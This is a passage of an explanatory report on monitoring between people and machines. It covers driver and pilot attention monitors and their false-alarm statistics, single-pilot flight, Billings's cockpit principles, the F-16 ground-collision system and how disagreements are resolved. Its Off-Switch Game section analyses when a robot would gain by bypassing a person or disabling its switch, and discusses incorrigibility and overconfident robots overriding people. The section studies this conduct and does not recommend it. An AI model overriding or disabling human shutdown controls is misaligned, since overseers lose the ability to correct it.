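*Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), written for EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, reviews many other signals. The table lists the main ones, with an example of what can make each misleading.

| Signal | What it may indicate | What can mislead it |
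|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eyelids | Where the person is looking, drowsiness | Sunglasses, changing light, naturally droopy eyelids |
| Steering and lane position | Drowsiness, distraction | A system that keeps the car in its lane by itself |
| Use of switches and controls | Whether the person is awake | Long periods with nothing to do |
| Response to a prompt | Whether the person is awake and responsive | Responding out of habit |
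| Heart rate | Workload, stress, fatigue | Talking or moving an arm |
| Electrical activity of the brain | Alertness, workload | Electromagnetic interference |

Software can estimate an operator's state by timing a signal, as the EU rules do with gaze, or by calculating the share of time the eyelids are closed. Heart rate means little unless the software can compare it with the same person's resting rate, which takes about five minutes to record beforehand. More elaborate systems combine several signals into one score.

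Designers then have to decide how high the score must be before the system gives a warning. Lowering this threshold makes warnings come earlier but causes more false alarms. Rutten and colleagues remark that a pilot may have to be asleep "(or dead) for several minutes" before strict software can reliably report it.

Escalating warnings partly avoid this problem, because the first warning can be mild enough to do little harm if it is false. An Airbus system from the early 2000s displayed a message if the pilots had not touched certain controls for a while, and sounded an alarm if another minute passed without activity. But a trial on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue, and that the system might also need to measure eye movements.

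### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even a perfect measurement of gaze does not reliably show whether a driver is paying attention. A driver who looks straight ahead while going over an argument with her boss produces much the same gaze reading as one who is watching the traffic. The EU rules do not require cars to tell the two apart, although manufacturers may add ways to detect this kind of distraction. Conversely, a driver who spends four seconds trying to understand a dashboard warning light is thinking about the car, but the system will classify him as distracted.

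Asking operators to respond seems a more direct way to check that they are alert. Many trains have a dead man's switch, which the driver must operate regularly to stop the train from braking. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, the foot pedal stayed activated even though the driver was incapacitated. Drivers who are awake can also learn to operate a switch without thinking about it, and the repetition can injure muscles and joints. A question that required some thought would test attention better but would also distract people from their work.

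Combining signals works well only if they fail for different reasons. Sunglasses can spoil a camera's measurements of both gaze and eyelids, so eyelid data adds little when gaze data fails. The driver's steering would be a more useful signal in that case, but not if the car is steering itself, which is when an inattentive driver is hardest to detect and a monitor is most needed.

### Why most alarms can be false

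Suppose a driver is inattentive 2% of the time. A monitor catches 90% of the inattentive moments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attentive | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are right. The monitor judges attentive drivers much more accurately than that figure suggests, but attentive moments are 49 times as common as inattentive ones, so most of the alarms are false.

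Catching every inattentive moment would raise the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct only to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Its designers should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms, even if the monitor then misses a few more lapses.

A driver who gives these alarms little weight is, in a sense, well calibrated, since nearly three quarters of them are wrong. But the same habit may be dangerous in other conditions. If she is inattentive 20% of the time on a long night drive, and the monitor's error rates stay the same, 82% of its alarms will be right. By then, she may have spent months learning to ignore them. The EU rules allow manufacturers to adapt warnings to the driver's behaviour and the road conditions, which could help.

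She may also trust the monitor too much when it is silent. In the example, she is attentive 99.8% of the time when there is no alarm, but she would be attentive 98% of the time even without the monitor. If she starts to rely on it to catch her lapses, she may have more of them. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* calls this "behavioral adaption", and gives the example of drivers who look at their phones more when adaptive cruise control is keeping their distance from the car in front.

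False alarms matter more when the machine responds drastically. In 2021, the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that passively detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The deadline for the rule was November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports that no technology in production can do this accurately enough.

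Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, a detector that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would correctly stop about 127 million trips, but it would also stop about 227 million trips by sober drivers, so only 36% of its interventions would be right. NHTSA's estimate of these errors, "millions to tens of millions" a year, seems too low if the 99.9% applies to every trip. There is still a serious case for a detector, because crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. But sober drivers would have much more reason to complain about a car that won't start than about an unnecessary warning sound.

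### How well driver monitoring works on the road

The EU requirement has applied to all new cars for only five months, which is too short to judge its effect on crashes. Its approval test is also fairly easy. The spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair. Manufacturers must separately declare the system's limits, but a pass in the spot check is weak evidence that the system works for a bearded driver in sunglasses.

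The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, published a stricter set of criteria in March 2024. It rates the safeguards on partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. To get a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and slow the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists results for 14 systems, which fall into these grades:

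| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A system's overall grade is a poor measure of how well it monitors the driver. Ford's two systems were the only ones graded acceptable for driver monitoring, but both were graded poor overall, partly because of weaknesses in other safety features. General Motors' Super Cruise did well on reminders and emergency procedures but poorly on monitoring, so it may fail to detect inattention, although it responds strongly when it does.

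The IIHS ratings of partial driving automation safeguards measure design, not crashes, and cover cars from model years 2021 to 2024. Newer cars may be better. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Alexandra Mueller, who led the work, says many cars lack reminders that are early and forceful enough. Two later IIHS studies found that drivers using partial automation did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders.

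Research systems have had more encouraging results. An earlier NHTSA notice listed distinguishing between types of impairment as an unsolved problem. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, report that data from inside the vehicle can reveal distraction, drowsiness and intoxication, and largely distinguish between them. The distinction matters because a distracted driver needs to look up, while a drowsy one needs to stop and rest. They also found that staged alerts helped drowsy drivers stay in their lane, at least in the short term. But those drivers are still tired, and may take the improvement as a reason to keep driving.

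### One pilot awake in the cockpit

In a car, a monitor supplements the driver's own attention. Some aircraft manufacturers have wanted to use monitors to help replace a trained second pilot. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether airliners could fly with a single pilot. EASA commissioned a study whose main, more limited proposal was for one pilot to fly alone during the cruise, for up to two and a half hours at a time, while the other slept.

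Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) that nobody can currently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The main gaps were in detecting when the flying pilot is incapacitated, checking that pilot's decisions, and dealing with the resting pilot's grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes.

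A co-pilot can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating and changes in skin colour, and can then ask the other pilot about them. The project found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation, and judged the available sensors less accurate than a co-pilot. Its survey of European pilots, with 6,300 usable responses, asked what had made them doubt that a colleague was fit to fly:

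| Sign | Pilots who had noticed it |
|---|---|
| Closed eyes | 3,369 |
| Yawning | 2,427 |
| No response | 2,060 |
| Inappropriate actions or reactions | 1,943 |
| Irrational professional behaviour | 1,042 |
| Sweating | 582 |
| Pale skin | 543 |

A camera could detect the two most common signs. Recognising an inappropriate action is harder, because it requires knowing which actions are appropriate at that point in the flight. Software could check whether the pilot's inputs make sense, but a pilot may have no reason to make any for long periods during cruise.

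Co-pilots are far from perfect monitors. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, they took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice the problem, averaging 90 seconds. An impaired pilot may also deny that anything is wrong, and the co-pilot may hesitate to take over. The project still used the 90-second average as a benchmark for any replacement, and found that current technology would probably be slower.

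Sudden collapse is particularly hard to monitor because it is so rare. Rutten and colleagues put the risk for pilots aged 55 to 64 at no more than about one case per million flight hours. Even a monitor that gave only one false alarm every 10,000 hours would produce about 100 false alarms for each real collapse, and each false alarm would wake the sleeping pilot.

Subtle incapacitation seems to be much more common than sudden collapse, though nobody has reliable figures. Survey respondents reported taking control because of it about once every 1,667 flight hours on average. A few very high answers may have inflated that average, and many pilots counted fatigue as incapacitation. Even if the true rate were a hundredth of this, subtle incapacitation would still be about six times as common as sudden collapse. A monitor that could detect only a stopped heart or a slumped body would miss most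 cases.

Two simulator experiments help explain why the project didn't treat this as purely a medical problem. In one, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to during a medical emergency in the cabin. Nobody noticed the mistake until the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Sensors that measure whether a pilot is awake and healthy would not have caught this mistake.

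The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned monitoring systems. The study therefore shows that the case for one-pilot cruise is incomplete, but leaves open whether such flights could be safe enough. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and doubts whether anyone could ever manage the new risks adequately. Its members have jobs at stake and the manufacturers have sales at stake, but the researchers' objections do not depend on either interest.

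AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the change. Forbes BiH describes a new plan to certify "smart cockpits" first and collect data while two pilots are still flying. This seems sensible because it would show how often the monitors give false alarms before anyone's safety depends on them.

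### Privacy, surveillance and drivers who cheat

The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the cabin camera the most contentious of the July 2026 requirements. A camera that can follow a driver's eyes could also identify the driver or record what people do in their cars. The EU rules forbid the warning system to identify anyone and allow it to keep only the data it needs to work, in a closed loop. This deals well with the privacy risk from the warning system itself, but another program in the car might use the same camera, and these particular restrictions would not cover it.

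The objection is stronger at work, where people may be unable to refuse monitoring and could lose their jobs over the results. Rutten and colleagues cite research indicating that medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Pilots would have a similar reason to hide problems from a monitor that reported to their employer. Data protection and medical confidentiality laws may also prohibit routine monitoring of a pilot's heart or brain, and according to the project's final report, pilots would probably reject such intrusive methods. Designers may therefore have to do without some of the most direct evidence of a pilot's condition.

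The War on the Rocks article, whose authors include two serving US officers, argues that militaries should monitor their operators' performance as well as the AI's. It notes that aircrew already undergo continuous evaluation, but accepts that video may not suit every military job. The aircrew example is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all monitoring, but assessing how well somebody flies is less intrusive than recording their pulse on every shift.

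One compromise is for the monitor to warn the operator, or a colleague who can help, without keeping a record for managers. Operators then have much less reason to fear it. But an airline would find it harder to spot a roster that keeps exhausting its pilots, and investigators would have less evidence after an accident.

Some people will try to defeat a monitor whatever happens to the data. The War on the Rocks article describes drivers who slept while using Tesla's Autopilot and one who put a dog in the driver's seat. A weight on the steering wheel can fool some sensors that check for hands, so there is good reason to monitor gaze too. But a driver who holds a phone up in front of the windscreen is looking into a zone where the EU's minimum rules require no warning. Drivers can also legally switch off the system or its warnings, though both come back on the next time they start the car.

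Adding sensors makes cheating harder, but if any one of them can trigger an alarm, the extra sensors also tend to cause more false alarms and give honest drivers a reason to cheat. Another approach is to give the driver more to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers were more inclined to take an active role when the automation let them steer along with it. Their steering also gives the monitor something to measure, which it lacks when a driver only watches.

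## Mutual monitoring and who yields in a disagreement

In mutual monitoring, a person and a machine check each other. For example, when a car monitors its driver and the driver monitors the car's steering, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Billings called this cross-monitoring and included it in the principles for cockpit automation that he published at NASA in 1991. But the person and the machine will sometimes disagree, so designers have to decide in advance who has authority, meaning whose decision is carried out.

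### Billings's principles

Billings starts from the fact that pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight, and derives the rest more or less in order:

1. The person is in command, since the person is responsible and any automation can fail.
2. A commander has to be involved, with a meaningful job to do, even if that job is directing the automation.
3. Being involved requires information about how the flight is going.
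4. Some of that information has to be about the automation, so that the person can monitor it.
5. The automation has to be predictable, because otherwise the person can't tell a failure from normal behaviour.
6. The automation has to monitor the person, who also makes mistakes.
7. The person and the automation each have to know what the other intends.

Billings's first five principles describe a person supervising a machine, and the last two make the monitoring mutual. He thought flight computers already held enough data to catch many more pilot errors, such as wrong navigation entries that cause trouble long after someone types them in. He expected a pilot's decisions to be the hardest thing to monitor. If a pilot decides to do nothing, a machine cannot tell that decision from a failure to act. Autoland had this difficulty with the King Air crew 34 years later.

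Monitoring depends on knowing intent. A computer can check that an altitude is in the right format, but it can recognise a wrong altitude only if it has some representation of where the pilot is trying to go. The flight plan and the controller's clearance supply this on a normal flight, but emergencies are harder. Billings cites a study in which the handling of an in-flight emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, usually involving other aircraft. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these, though he could not prove it from the data.

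The first and sixth principles can conflict. If the machine correctly detects a pilot's mistake and the pilot ignores the warning, the first principle still requires the machine to yield.

### A procedure for disagreeing

Billings's principles suggest a step-by-step procedure, though he did not write one. In this invented example, an aircraft is descending towards a mountain airport.

| Step | The pilot has made a mistake | The computer has made a mistake |
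|---|---|---|
| Declare intent | The pilot enters a descent to 3,000 feet | The computer displays a left turn in two minutes |
| Compare | The computer finds a 3,400-foot ridge on the route | The pilot sees a thunderstorm to the left |
| Challenge | The computer displays the ridge and its distance | The pilot rejects the turn and marks the storm |
| Respond | The pilot corrects the altitude, or enters a turn before the ridge | The computer offers another route, or shows that the turn passes behind the storm |
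| Escalate | Without a response, the computer sounds an alarm and alerts the co-pilot | The pilot asks air traffic control |
| Yield | Whoever lacks authority gives way | Whoever lacks authority gives way |

A challenge should state the fact that the other party may have missed. A pilot can check a warning of "ridge at 3,400 feet", whereas from "unsafe altitude" she learns only that the computer disagrees. Escalation works best if it reaches someone with different information, such as a controller whose separate radar can settle a dispute that rechecking the same display would not.

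The procedure has people declare their intent because many goals can fit the same behaviour, which makes inferring intent unreliable. Billings mentions that the MD-11, a new airliner in 1991, nevertheless tried to infer its pilots' intent in some phases of flight and adjusted itself to match.

At Nagoya, the procedure failed at the challenge step because the autopilots could not register the first officer's push on the control wheel as an objection. Neither the first officer nor the autopilots yielded until the aircraft was nearly uncontrollable.

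A crew two minutes from the ridge can go through all six steps in the table, but a crew three seconds away has time only for the last row. The rule about who yields therefore has to include a default for when nobody has time to discuss it.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the person misses 10% of dangers and the machine misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 5% = 0.5% of dangers, or one in 200. If the person misses every danger that the machine misses, both miss 5%, and the person might as well not be checking. In general,

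P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine misses)

The separate records of the human and the machine do not show how often one misses a danger that the other has also missed. Suppose one misses 5% of dangers and the other misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5% of dangers. If the second instead misses 40% of the dangers that the first misses, both miss 2%, four times as many.

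Errors can coincide even if the person and machine never influence each other, because the same conditions may be hard for both. Here is one way to get the same overall records:

| | Share of dangers | Person misses | Machine misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Fog | 10% | 55% | 41% | 22.6% |
| All weather | 100% | 10% | 5% | 2.3% |

The errors are independent within each kind of weather, but the team still misses 2.3% of dangers, nearly all of them in fog. A machine that missed 10% of dangers in every kind of weather would have twice this machine's miss rate on its own, but it would be a better partner for this person because together they would miss only 1%.

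Teams also have to decide who can stop an action. Suppose the person wrongly objects to 2% of safe actions and the machine to 5%, and that all their errors are independent:

| Who can stop the action | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 10% | 2% |
| Only the machine | 5% | 5% |
| Either of them | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Only both together | 14.5% | 0.1% |

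If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, letting the person stop actions as well as the machine prevents 4.5 more dangerous actions in every 100,000, and stops about 1,900 more safe ones. That is roughly 420 unnecessary stops for each extra danger caught. This may be a good trade if stopping means abandoning a landing and trying again. It is a bad one if stopping means braking hard on a motorway, which creates a danger of its own. (False alarms from operator monitors raise the same problem.)

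Independence can also decline as people get used to a machine. Billings describes altitude alerts and take-off warnings that manufacturers installed as backups but pilots came to rely on after years of dependable service. Before accidents at Detroit and Dallas, crews apparently did not check that their aircraft was set up correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them also failed.

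If this kind of reliance leads the person to miss half of what the machine misses, the team's miss rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The loss is easy to overlook because 2.5% is still much lower than the 10% the person missed before working with the machine.

Designers can rely on the operator in the same way, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking. Two remedies are to give the operator and the machine separate sensors and, if there is time, to have the operator record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Adding a second monitor to check the first helps less than it seems to, and Billings warned that designing warnings for failed warnings could become "an endless chain".

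### The off-switch game

So far the machine has had no control over whether the person can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that chooses its own actions would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the person, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

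The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain whether the action would be good for her. A perfectly rational person would allow the action only if it benefited her, so the robot cannot lose by waiting for her decision, and it gains on average if there is any chance that the action is harmful. If she switches the robot off, that is evidence that the action was bad, because her decision, unlike a lightning strike, depends on whether the action would benefit her.

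Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.95 and −5 otherwise:

acting immediately = 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.65

waiting for a perfect judge = 0.95 × 2 = 1.90

Real people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad, then

waiting = 1.90*r* − 0.25(1 − *r*)

This is more than 1.65 only if *r* is greater than 1.90 ÷ 2.15, or about 88%. Below that, a robot that cares only about the person's welfare does better by ignoring her. The threshold depends on the robot's confidence and on the stakes:

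| Chance of +2 | Otherwise | Value of acting | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −5 | 1.65 | 88% |
| 99% | −5 | 1.93 | 98% |
| 95% | −50 | −0.60 | 57% |

In the last row, acting is worse than switching off, so the robot compares waiting with the value of switching off, which is 0. Even a person only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore worth consulting. In the second row, the robot is so confident that almost nobody is worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the robot is certain of the person's preferences, it has reason to defer only if that person is perfectly rational.

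A single accuracy figure can be misleading because the person's two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. The person in the monitoring example misses 10% of dangerous actions but stops only 2% of safe ones. Waiting for her decision is worth 1.84, well above the value of acting without it. If she stopped 15% of safe actions, waiting would be a mistake even if she caught every dangerous one. The paper's example of a person not worth waiting for is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

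### Assumptions and criticisms

The result depends on four assumptions: the robot's goal is the person's benefit, she understands what it is proposing, there is only one decision, and waiting does no harm. The last assumption often fails in an emergency. Even a perfect judge adds only 0.25 in the first example, so if the delay subtracts 0.3, the robot should act without her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game also assumes the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original game's mathematical assumptions about the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and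 errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A more worrying problem is a robot that is wrong about its own uncertainty. Suppose it thinks its action has a 99% chance of being good, when the true chance is 90%. It calculates that it should wait only for a person who is right at least 98% of the time, so it acts without waiting for one who is right 95% of the time. Acting is really worth 1.30, while waiting would have been worth about 1.69. The robot's overconfidence leads it to override a person who should have stopped it, and overconfident robots are the ones that most need an off switch.

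Making the robot extremely uncertain would lead it to consult the person more but make worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this decline in its choices is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites two other sources of criticism. One is Ryan Carey's 2018 paper on "incorrigibility", or resistance to correction, in this family of models. The other is an argument called the problem of fully updated deference. As the robot learns what the person wants, it learns less and less from her decisions, until it has no reason to defer to her. This would be harmless if the robot had learned correctly, but if it had learned the wrong thing, it would stop deferring when nothing else could correct it.

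What each side can observe matters too, as that paper's title suggests. If the robot's sensors show that a runway is clear but the person can see only fog, she may switch the robot off for good reasons and still be wrong. The robot would then have an incentive to bypass her even though she is perfectly rational. It could also show her the sensor reading, if she has time to look at it and reason to believe it.

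These criticisms make the game a poor basis for a safety device, but it still helps identify when a machine would gain by overriding people. A designer can instead make the switch work whatever the robot computes. Billings's first principle is a rule of this kind, but it creates a different problem when the person is in no condition to command.

### Leaving the last word to the person

Under a human veto, the machine may warn and advise, but the person's decision stands. Billings wanted automation to have limited authority and objected to designs he considered potentially "insubordinate". His example was an electronic engine controller that cut an engine to idle if it detected the engine turning too fast, whether or not the aircraft's other engines were working.

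Billings also opposed hard limits, which prevent pilots from exceeding an aircraft's normal limits, unless there was a very strong reason for them. He preferred "soft" limits, which a pilot can override. One pilot of a large airliner had reported banking at 50° to avoid a collision. Others had exceeded the force their aircraft were meant to withstand, and nearly all had brought them back, though with damage. Hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres, but these cases don't show how many accidents such limits would prevent.

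A veto can take two forms. In management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. In management by exception, it goes ahead unless someone objects. Billings thought consent might keep pilots more involved, but admitted nobody knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. In the off-switch example, waiting for a person who approves everything is worth 1.65, the same as acting without asking.

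The veto also requires a person able to use it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a veto but lacked the information to use it well, and an unconscious pilot cannot use one at all.

### Taking over at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter reverses the usual arrangement by taking control from the pilot for a few seconds. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

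Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how the system saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. He was about four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up.

The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. A system that prevented every crash while switched on, but annoyed pilots into switching it off on a tenth of flights, would prevent 90% of crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers wanted the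 system to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record without getting in the pilot's way.

To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort limit, and then rate how anxious they had been. They used these flights to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and the point when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a worse guide than time because a given height allows much less time in a steep dive than in level flight.

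This timing also means that the system does not have to infer what the pilot is trying to do, such as attack a target or practise low flying. It assumes only that the pilot does not want to hit the ground, and it waits until almost any capable pilot would already have pulled up. By then, continued descent is strong evidence that something is wrong.

The procedure for disagreeing is minimal. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows. Their movement signals what the system intends to do and serves as a challenge to the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, the machine takes over. The pilot can override it, so an alert pilot still makes the final decision.

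### The F-16 system's record

In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were representative, the failure rate is below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The US Air Force began using the system in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots as of July 2020. A later AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives totals of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

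Some of these pilots might have survived anyway. The student regained consciousness after the system had started the pull-up and then pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke up after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). But chance probably would not have saved most of the others, since crashes into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

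In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Joseph Lyons recalls that pilots initially did not like the system taking full control of their aircraft. The 15 test pilots he and his colleagues interviewed said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the warning from the chevrons and a manoeuvre that matched their training.

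Test pilots had far more exposure to the system than most people who fly with it, so their views may not be typical. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots and found that the system was generally well received among them too. According to slides published by the National Academies, the wider research sampled about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018.

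Lyons and colleagues worry more about pilots trusting the system too much. Pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively, and they could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If they don't, they will lose some of the safety it provides.

Auto-GCAS can also fail together with the pilot. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared over the sea at night. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a fault in the mission computer that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto-GCAS, and Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that the system would not have worked anyway because it takes its data from the same computer. If he is right, this one fault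 would have left neither the pilot nor Auto-GCAS able to monitor the flight path, however rarely each failed separately.

The arrangement is spreading regardless. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of jet. Israel is buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

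Last-moment takeover suits the danger of hitting the ground unusually well, because nobody wants to crash, the terrain stays where the map shows it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A machine that took over a Patriot battery at the last moment would have none of these advantages. It would have to decide whether an object on the radar was hostile, and waiting would not make the answer obvious.

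### Dividing the work by agreement

Most work in a control room lasts for hours, and no single manoeuvre would solve its problems. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried having the person and machine agree on who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes DLR's Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which came out of a four-year project. DIRC does some air traffic control tasks by itself and, throughout a shift, coordinates with the human controller on how to divide the rest.

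This allocation should prevent many disagreements, because only one party is responsible for each aircraft or task at any time. But it adds the risk that each party will think the other has the job. Both therefore also need to know the current allocation, which changes during the shift.

According to DLR, human controllers working with DIRC in simulations handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector of airspace. This best result measures capacity, so it doesn't show whether the teams made fewer mistakes or whether the controllers caught DIRC's mistakes.

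A bigger problem is that DIRC could fail when the sector is 25% over the limit for a controller working without it. Billings's rule was that automation should not load a system beyond what people could manage if the automation failed. He contrasted this with a considerably different approach in a plan for automating American air traffic control. Following his rule strictly would give up most of the extra capacity. A weaker version might allow the extra traffic if a second digital controller could take over, or if neighbouring sectors could absorb the aircraft quickly enough. Either backup would have to be independent of whatever made DIRC fail.

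DLR's project also built an assistant that helps pilots choose alternative routes and airports. Before relying on it, pilots wanted to know why it made its recommendations and what its limitations were, which suggests they expected to disagree with it sometimes.

### Reasonable disagreements

A person and a machine can disagree without either having made an obvious mistake. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) calls these "reasonable disagreements" and proposes that how people handle them depends on their mental model of the machine. People who see it as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical question about data and methods, while those who see it as something like a human teammate may treat it as a conflict between two accounts of what is happening, and may take it personally.

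For technical disagreements, the theory uses the Brunswik lens model, which represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose a person and a computer each judge whether an aircraft is hostile, and each calls it hostile if the total is above 0.5. The numbers here are invented:

| Cue | Strength of cue | Person's weight | Computer's weight | Person's score | Computer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
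| No reply to identification query | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Speed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Heading | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | 0.47 | 0.67 |

They agree on every fact but reach opposite conclusions. The table shows that they disagree about how much a missing reply means, which they can settle with evidence such as how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. A team could settle this before an aircraft like the Tornado appears.

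In an experiment by the same group, people judged whether a figure was a threat, using cues they could see and others that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. They weighted the cues fairly rationally, but underweighted some that the partner reported. For instance, they gave aggression less weight when the partner detected it than when they could see it themselves.

Other disagreements are between stories and can't be reduced to weights. A parole board, for example, may compare a future in which a prisoner goes home to a supportive family with one in which the prisoner goes back to drug dealers. An operator may also have a story about the team in which she is its leader. If a robot gives her a menial task, she may object to the loss of status even if the allocation is efficient. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a machine with good language skills could help by explaining its purpose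 and asking about hers.

They call the theory preliminary, since few machines have yet been capable of such conflicts and there is little evidence. The two kinds of disagreement also overlap in practice. An intelligence analyst can treat two rival stories as a technical problem, and an engineer can take a dispute about statistics as an insult. The advice to match the remedy to the kind of dispute may still be useful. According to the review, operators have commonly ignored conflicting automation, which protects them from its mistakes but also makes them miss its good advice.

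Dialogue is risky too, because the machine may persuade a person who was right, as the chatbot often did in the experiment on drone alerts. A designer who measured success by how often the two sides ended up agreeing would have counted those cases as successes. It would be better to measure how often the party that was right changed its mind.

Compromise also works better for judgements than for actions. If a person puts the chance of a threat at 40% and a machine puts it at 60%, 50% may be a sensible estimate. But if one wants to pass to the left of a mountain and the other to the right, a course halfway between would hit it. Similarly, the A300 at Nagoya had its elevators set for a descent and its stabiliser set for a climb.

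## Requirements, hazard analysis and regulation

Engineers cannot test the instruction that each side must be able to check the other, because it doesn't specify what each side has to notice, how quickly, or how often it may fail. Published requirements can be just as vague. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) quotes one: "The autonomous teammate shall monitor the actions and performance of the human teammate(s)." A developer could claim that a system met this requirement even if it recorded a pilot's inputs and never used them.

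### From a principle to a pass mark

A measurable version for an airliner might be:

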